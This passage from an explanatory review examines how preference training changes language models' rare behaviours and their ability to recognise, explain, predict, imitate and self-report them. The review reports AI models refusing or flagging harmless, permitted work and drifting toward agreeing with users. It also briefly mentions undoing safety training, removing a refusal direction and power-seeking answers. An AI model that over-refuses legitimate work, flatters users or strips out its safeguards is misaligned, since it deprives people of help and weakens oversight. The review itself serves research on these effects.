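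Some of the difference in such tests may come from the new response format. In *ShallowDefend*, even the version without safety training differed from the original model from the first token onwards, because it too had learned to assess before answering. In *SAVeR²*, the format is a less likely explanation because the difference on general prompts was small. But a lasting difference doesn't prove that the model would abandon a harmful answer halfway through.

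### Toxicity can return after harmless fine-tuning

If a model has lost an ability, training on unrelated material should not restore it. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six models that their developers had already made less toxic. They trained for one epoch on Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. The table shows the share of responses to 2,400 prompts that an automatic classifier judged toxic. Microsoft has not released the pretrained Phi models.

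| Model | Pretrained | After the developer's training | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in every model except Llama-2-7B, where the change was too small to distinguish from no change. The tests always took each model's most likely next token, so the increase means that more prompts led to toxic text even without random sampling.

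Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models may have been forgetting their safety training or picking up patterns from Dolly. Forgetting should move each model's toxicity back towards its pretrained level, while picking up patterns from Dolly should bring different models to a similar level. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B ended up close to their pretrained levels, but Gemma-2B went well past its own, and Llama-2-7B moved slightly further away. All six models finished between 5.8% and 8.8%, a narrower range than before, which fits the second explanation somewhat better.

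The models probably did not learn to write toxic text from Dolly. Yang and colleagues' finding that DPO works through many small shifts suggests how ordinary training could disrupt their combined effect, although Hawkins and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. The developers also trained the models on more than preference pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the effects of preference training alone persist.

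It is hard to predict whether further fine-tuning will make toxic responses more or less common. Among versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that other developers had fine-tuned, one for German gave fewer toxic responses to the most provocative prompts (5.7%, compared with 7.2% for the original), while one for Chinese gave more (10.2%). People with access to a model's weights can also deliberately undo its safety training.

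### One in a million

A behaviour with a small probability can still occur many times over enough requests. If its probability is $p$ per request, the expected number of occurrences in $N$ requests is $Np$. At one in a million, 100 million requests would produce about 100 occurrences. A test of 1,000 requests would have only a 0.1% chance of finding the behaviour, and a test would need about 3 million requests to have a 95% chance.

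A behaviour can still occur after a large fall in its log-probability. Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 5% of its responses, and training lowers the log-probability of every such response by 10. The behaviour becomes about 22,000 times rarer, but the model would still show it around 230 times in 100 million requests.

The probability also varies between requests, and a few requests may account for most of the risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. For each request, they estimate the probability that a response shows the behaviour, even if no sampled response has done so. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

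Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test set, then extend the curve to larger $n$. Suppose $-\log Q$ is 16 for the worst request in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000. The curve then predicts 4 for the worst in 10,000 and 2 for the worst in 100,000. The worst request in 100 therefore has about a one in 9 million chance of producing the behaviour, so a test of that size would almost certainly miss it, while the worst in 100,000 has a 14% chance.

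Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases across all their test sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities rather than just the highest. It also worked fairly well on harmless-looking requests, when they used it to predict how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

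Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any request would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

These forecasts covered at most about a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, while a popular model may receive billions of requests. They also assume that future requests resemble those in the test, so the method can estimate how often a rare behaviour will occur in familiar situations, but it can't find one that appears only in situations the test leaves out.

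## Can the model still recognise and discuss what it was trained not to do?

After preference training, language models can usually still recognise the behaviour it made rare. But they are worse than pretrained models at predicting how people act in long interactions. They also play villains less convincingly than heroes, although nobody has shown that preference training is the reason.

A model could lose one ability and keep the others. Take a model that developers trained not to write insults:

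| Ability | Example of a task | What the model has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Is this comment an insult? | "Yes" or "No" |
| Explaining | Why is it insulting? | Ordinary prose, perhaps with a short quotation |
| Predicting | Would an angry customer reply with an insult? | A choice or a probability |
| Imitating | Write a line for a rude character | A new insult |
| Self-report | How often do you insult people? | A statement about itself |

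### What the mechanism predicts

Labelling an insult doesn't require writing one, so training a model to make insults less likely doesn't directly lower the probability of the label. The training could still affect the label through shared parameters, but the information the label depends on probably survives, since DPO left the vectors that promote toxic words in GPT-2 almost unchanged.

To imitate insulting speech, the model must produce the same text that training made less likely, though after a different prompt. If training lowers the logit of each word in an insult by 3 relative to all other words, and the full reduction also applies when a user requests fictional dialogue, a word that had a 30% chance of coming next would have a 2% chance. Quoting is affected much less. If the user supplies the insult and asks the model to repeat it, each word might start at 99.9% and fall only to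 98%, so the model would still copy a ten-word insult correctly about 82% of the time.

Training can also change how readily a model applies a label without changing how well it tells cases apart. Researchers separate the two with a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of real cases that the model flags, $F$ is the share of harmless cases it flags, and $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A model that flags 95% of insults and 40% of harmless comments has a $d'$ of 1.9, as does one that flags 60% of insults and 5% of harmless comments. The second model misses many more insults, but lowering its threshold for flagging would fix that.

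### A moral test with no innocent cases

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, report that preference training reduced errors on a machine-ethics benchmark by an average of 31% in relative terms. They ran SFT on three Pythia models and Llama-7B, then trained separate copies with PPO and DPO on HH-RLHF. They asked each model whether each of 983 briefly described actions was against human morality. The share of "No" answers, which counted as errors, fell from 56.8% before SFT to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO.

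All 983 actions were morally wrong, so a model that always answered "Yes" would get a perfect score. The same models' rate of agreement with stereotypes, where "Yes" was the wrong answer, rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8, mostly during SFT. The paper attributes the increase to a growing tendency to agree with users, and a tendency to say "Yes" could also explain the ethics result.

The 2024 version of *More RLHF, More Trust?* gives another reason for doubt. It used a similar test but compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly, and DPO made the results slightly worse. For Pythia 6.9B, the error rate rose from 37.8% to 53.9%. Before any preference training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model was wrong 96.9% of the time and the 70-million-parameter model 0.1%. The small model can't have had better moral judgement than one 40 times its size, so the score must largely reflect which answer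 a model gives by default.

### Labelling harmful text

Tests that include harmless cases are more informative. Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, asked the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models to judge whether chatbot responses were harmful. The instruction-tuned versions generally did better. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B Instruct was right about 79% of the time on one dataset and 95% on another. The instruction-tuned versions also received fuller instructions in their prompts, which may explain part of their advantage.

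Mistral-7B-Instruct was an exception. About nine in ten of the responses it flagged were real cases, but judging by its scores, it found at most about a quarter of all real cases. This looks more like a very high threshold for flagging harm than an inability to recognise it.

Training a model for one task can also make it harder to get a label from it. Azmat and colleagues tested two "aligners", models trained to rewrite harmful responses and leave safe ones unchanged. When asked for a label, the aligners usually returned a revised response. The researchers instead inferred labels from how much the output differed from the input. With this method, one aligner caught up to 98.7% of harmful responses, but at least 40% of the responses it flagged were harmless.

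Chat models can also flag harmless comments as harmful. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested eleven models on 30,000 news-site comments that people had judged harmless. Every model wrongly flagged a larger share of comments with offensive words than of those without, and larger models generally made fewer mistakes. But models also flagged comments without offensive words. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged "Yes you are," and in tests of GPT-4o on three datasets, roughly half of the false alarms contained no offensive words.

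The errors go in both directions. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that Llama-2-7B and Mixtral flagged too many harmless statements about sensitive groups and topics on two datasets, but not on a third, and that GPT-3.5 was not oversensitive. Neither study of over-flagging tested pretrained versions of the models, so preference training may not be the cause. Together with Mistral's missed cases, these results give no sign that preference training consistently shifts the threshold for flagging in one direction.

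According to *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024), GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 classified hate speech with 80% to 90% accuracy but had trouble telling hateful posts from posts that quoted hateful words to oppose them.

### Refusals that hide an ability

A model may refuse to label something it is able to label. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), most models almost never refused to judge whether combinations of images and text were hateful, but GPT-5 refused a significant number. When the researchers used a framework that presents the task as reaching a verdict, GPT-5's refusals fell to 77 items (6.5%), so it was able to judge many of the items it had refused.

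Models also refuse some requests whose answers would be harmless. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines refusals to rewrite hateful text without the hate. Training that makes hateful text less likely can't directly explain these refusals, because the model only has to write the cleaned-up version.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why models refuse harmless requests. Safety training often consists of SFT on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns to associate refusing with features of the wording, and some of those features also occur in harmless requests. On this account, raising the probability of refusals is enough to cause the problem, even if training doesn't explicitly push any response down.

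Researchers can easily test whether a model will quote a text by asking it to repeat the text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses this method to track which topics models refuse to repeat texts about. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused because a text was too long rather than because of its topic, so the researchers shortened those texts and tried again.

### Explaining the label

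The evidence on explanations is limited. Wang, Yu and colleagues asked GPT models to explain why they had flagged harmless comments as toxic. The answers were vague and followed a template. The explanation for "Can you read?" was that someone probably meant to belittle another person's intelligence.

This was a poor test of whether a model can explain real toxicity. The researchers told the model to explain why harmless comments were toxic, so no good explanation existed. They also didn't test a pretrained model for comparison.

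Preference training can also improve explanations. *SMARTER* (2025) applies DPO and a related method, KTO, in a framework for detecting toxic text and explaining the verdict. If the rejected response is a bad explanation of an insult, training pushes down the probability of that explanation, not that of the insult. The effect on a model's ability to discuss a subject therefore depends partly on what the rejected responses contain.

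### Predicting what people do

A useful model of human behaviour has to predict bluffing and retaliation as well as cooperation. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of pretrained and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions made by people. The decisions came from games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, and from repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate.

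The prompt described the game and everything that had happened so far, and the model had to fill in the next decision. Shapira and colleagues took the probability of a word such as "accept", relative to the other options, as the model's prediction. They then correlated these predictions with people's actual choices. The table shows how often each type of model had the higher correlation.

| Setting | Pretrained model better | Post-trained model better |
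|---|---|---|
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The prompt format doesn't explain the difference, because pretrained models still won about five times as often whether both models were given plain text or both were given the chat format. In bargaining and negotiation, they won 105 comparisons to 3 when the question was what a human would do, and 100 to 6 when the prompt described a selfish player.

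Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves models towards behaviour that raters approve of. People tend to behave in more textbook ways in simple, one-off decisions, which would explain why post-trained models did better on those decisions. In longer games, people respond to how the other player has treated them.

The formula for the ideal RLHF model shows how this could happen. Suppose a pretrained model correctly predicts that 40% of people would retaliate and 60% would cooperate. If cooperating earns 0.2 more reward and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model gives retaliation a probability of 8%. That may be a better guide to how the model should act, but it is a much worse forecast of what people would do.

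They conclude that post-training preserves the relevant knowledge and changes only which behaviour the model produces. Their evidence is that post-trained models did better in some settings, including lotteries, so the models had not simply become less capable. But success with lotteries doesn't show that post-training preserved knowledge of how people retaliate in the tenth round of a game.

A fairer test would ask the model directly what percentage of people would reject an offer. The instruction-tuned models in the section on variety could describe an even spread of answers but could not produce one. Post-trained models might similarly be able to state how people behave even though their own choices don't reflect it.

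The comparison also covers all of post-training, including SFT, so it shows that something in the process makes these predictions worse, but not whether the downward push is responsible.

### Playing villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested imitation by asking chat models to play fictional characters. They chose 200 characters at each of four moral levels and gave the model a character profile and a scene. A language model then looked for lines that didn't fit the character and rated each inconsistency from 1 to 5. The score was

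$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the ratings, $D_m$ is the worst single rating, and $T$ is the number of turns of dialogue.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not necessarily malicious. Letting the models reason first didn't help.

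In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote it as a shouting match with insults and threats, while GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits that fitted the characters better. Claude could evidently still write hostile dialogue, but it failed to portray calculated deceit.

Yi and colleagues attribute the problem to safety training, because deceit and selfishness conflict with the honest and helpful behaviour that developers train for. Their figures only partly support this. If that conflict were the main cause, cruel characters should be harder to portray than loyal ones. But among villains, the average penalty was 3.74 for loyal characters, compared with 3.54 for deceitful ones and 3.52 for selfish ones. Cruel villains had an average penalty of 3.33, which was lower than the 3.43 for loyal heroes.

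Yi and colleagues also point to the low scores of Claude models, which they describe as strongly aligned. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 16th out of 18 models at playing villains, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max scored lower.

Villains may be harder to write, because a manipulative character has to say one thing and want another. The study didn't test pretrained models, so it can't separate this from an effect of training. The language model that did the scoring may also be worse at judging a subtle deception than an act of kindness. Even if post-training is partly responsible, the cause could be the general loss of variety and originality rather than training that lowers the probability of villainous text in particular.

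### Reports about the model itself

A model can correctly describe its behaviour without access to its internal state. It might have learned from its training data that chatbots rarely insult people, or it might infer its tendencies from what it has already written. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore doesn't count a report as introspective awareness if the model could have inferred it from its earlier outputs.

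*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a stricter test. Researchers add a vector that represents a concept, such as "bread", to the model's running representation of the text, then ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. On other trials they inject nothing, to measure how often the model claims to detect a thought that isn't there.

The pretrained version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the checkpoint after SFT also gave many false alarms. The checkpoint after DPO was the first to give almost no false alarms and detect real injections at a moderate rate.

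To find out what made the difference, the researchers trained copies of the OLMo SFT checkpoint in different ways, using 5,000 preference pairs. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

| Further training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| SFT on chosen responses | −13.5 |
| SFT on chosen responses, with a KL penalty | −15.6 |
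| SFT on rejected responses | −16.2 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO on shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

Only training that contrasted the chosen responses with the rejected ones, in the right direction, produced reliable detection. SFT on the chosen responses alone failed, which is good evidence that the contrast matters. The subject of the preference data mattered much less, since removing any one domain left the ability in place.

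Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The model detected and correctly named the concept in 7.0% of injections after DPO, compared with 4.6% after SFT on chosen responses. DPO may therefore have mainly taught the model to say "No" by default, although the researchers also found internal features in Gemma that override this default when they inject a concept.

Learned refusals seem to suppress these reports. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's internal activity associated with refusing, detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. Preference training can therefore help a model detect a change in its internal state while making it less likely to report the change.

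Detecting an injected concept is very different from recognising one's own tendencies. A model that can detect the injected concept "bread" might not recognise that it insults one user in a thousand.

Two other studies come closer to that question. In the first, *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), models predicted whether they would refuse a request. Llama 405B was very good at distinguishing requests it would refuse from those it would answer ($d'$ = 3.29), but it predicted refusal too often. A model with this $d'$ could correctly predict 99.6% of its refusals while also predicting refusal for 26% of the requests it would answer. However, training encouraged refusal, and a model might be worse at predicting behaviour that training made rare.

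*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) tested GPT-4o models fine-tuned on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which had made GPT-4o more toxic in the researchers' earlier work. These models rated themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after the researchers trained them to behave well again. This suggests that self-reports can follow changes in behaviour. It doesn't show whether a model can report a tendency that remains after preference training but almost never appears.

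### Never having seen the behaviour

Developers can also make a behaviour rarer by removing examples of it from the pretraining data. This carries a different risk, because the model may never learn to recognise the behaviour.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues (2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on data with different amounts of toxic text filtered out. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxic text. On every test set, the model that identified it best was trained on data from an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents instead.

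Having less data doesn't explain the loss. When the researchers filtered out low-quality documents instead, the models got better at identifying toxic text, even when the filter removed more than half of the dataset.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B on a constant amount of clean web text plus different amounts of posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for offensive content. These posts made up as much as 25% of the data. They trained each version twice. The model's ability to detect toxic text improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts grew.

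The researchers then trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of individual parts of each model. The classifiers' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher for the model trained on 25% 4chan data than for the model trained on none, but more of them were highly accurate.

Including 4chan data in training made toxicity easier to control. Models trained with this data wrote more toxic text at first. But when researchers shifted the models' internal activity away from toxicity, those trained with moderate amounts of 4chan data wrote less toxic text than those trained on clean data alone. A toy experiment may explain this result. When a small network saw few examples of a pattern, its representation of that pattern overlapped more with those of other patterns. This overlap makes it harder to change one pattern without affecting the others.

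The models with more 4chan data were also trained on more text overall, which may partly explain their better detection. But the two studies' results are consistent, and Longpre and colleagues' result can't come from extra data. Filtering examples out of pretraining therefore seems more likely than preference training to damage recognition. No study has compared the two methods on the same model.

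### The missing experiment

Most of this evidence comes from released models, which differ in their pretraining data, SFT data, preference pairs and later reinforcement learning. Comparing a pretrained model with its post-trained version removes only the first of these differences. The OLMo experiment is the closest to a clean test, but it covers only one kind of self-report.

A better experiment would start with a single SFT checkpoint and a set of preference pairs whose rejected responses all show the same behaviour, such as insults. Researchers would train one copy with ordinary DPO and another with the downward push removed, keeping the data and the upward push the same. They would then test both copies, and the original checkpoint, on all five abilities:

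- **Labelling:** insults mixed with harmless comments and with comments that quote insults, scored with $d'$ as well as accuracy.
- **Explaining:** reasons why real insults are insulting, rated by people who don't know which model wrote them.
- **Predicting:** both the model's own choice in a human's position and its stated estimate of how many people would make that choice.
- **Imitating:** rude characters and equally complex polite ones, plus a request to copy insults word for word.
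- **Self-report:** the model's estimate of how often it insults people, compared with the measured rate.

The researchers would have to count refusals separately from wrong answers. They would also need to compare the copies at points in training where insults are equally rare. Otherwise, any extra damage from DPO might be due to it having suppressed the behaviour further.

If the mechanism works as described above, the two copies should label insults about equally well, but the copy trained with the downward push should be worse at writing new ones. If that copy were also worse at labelling, the downward push would be affecting more than the text it targets.
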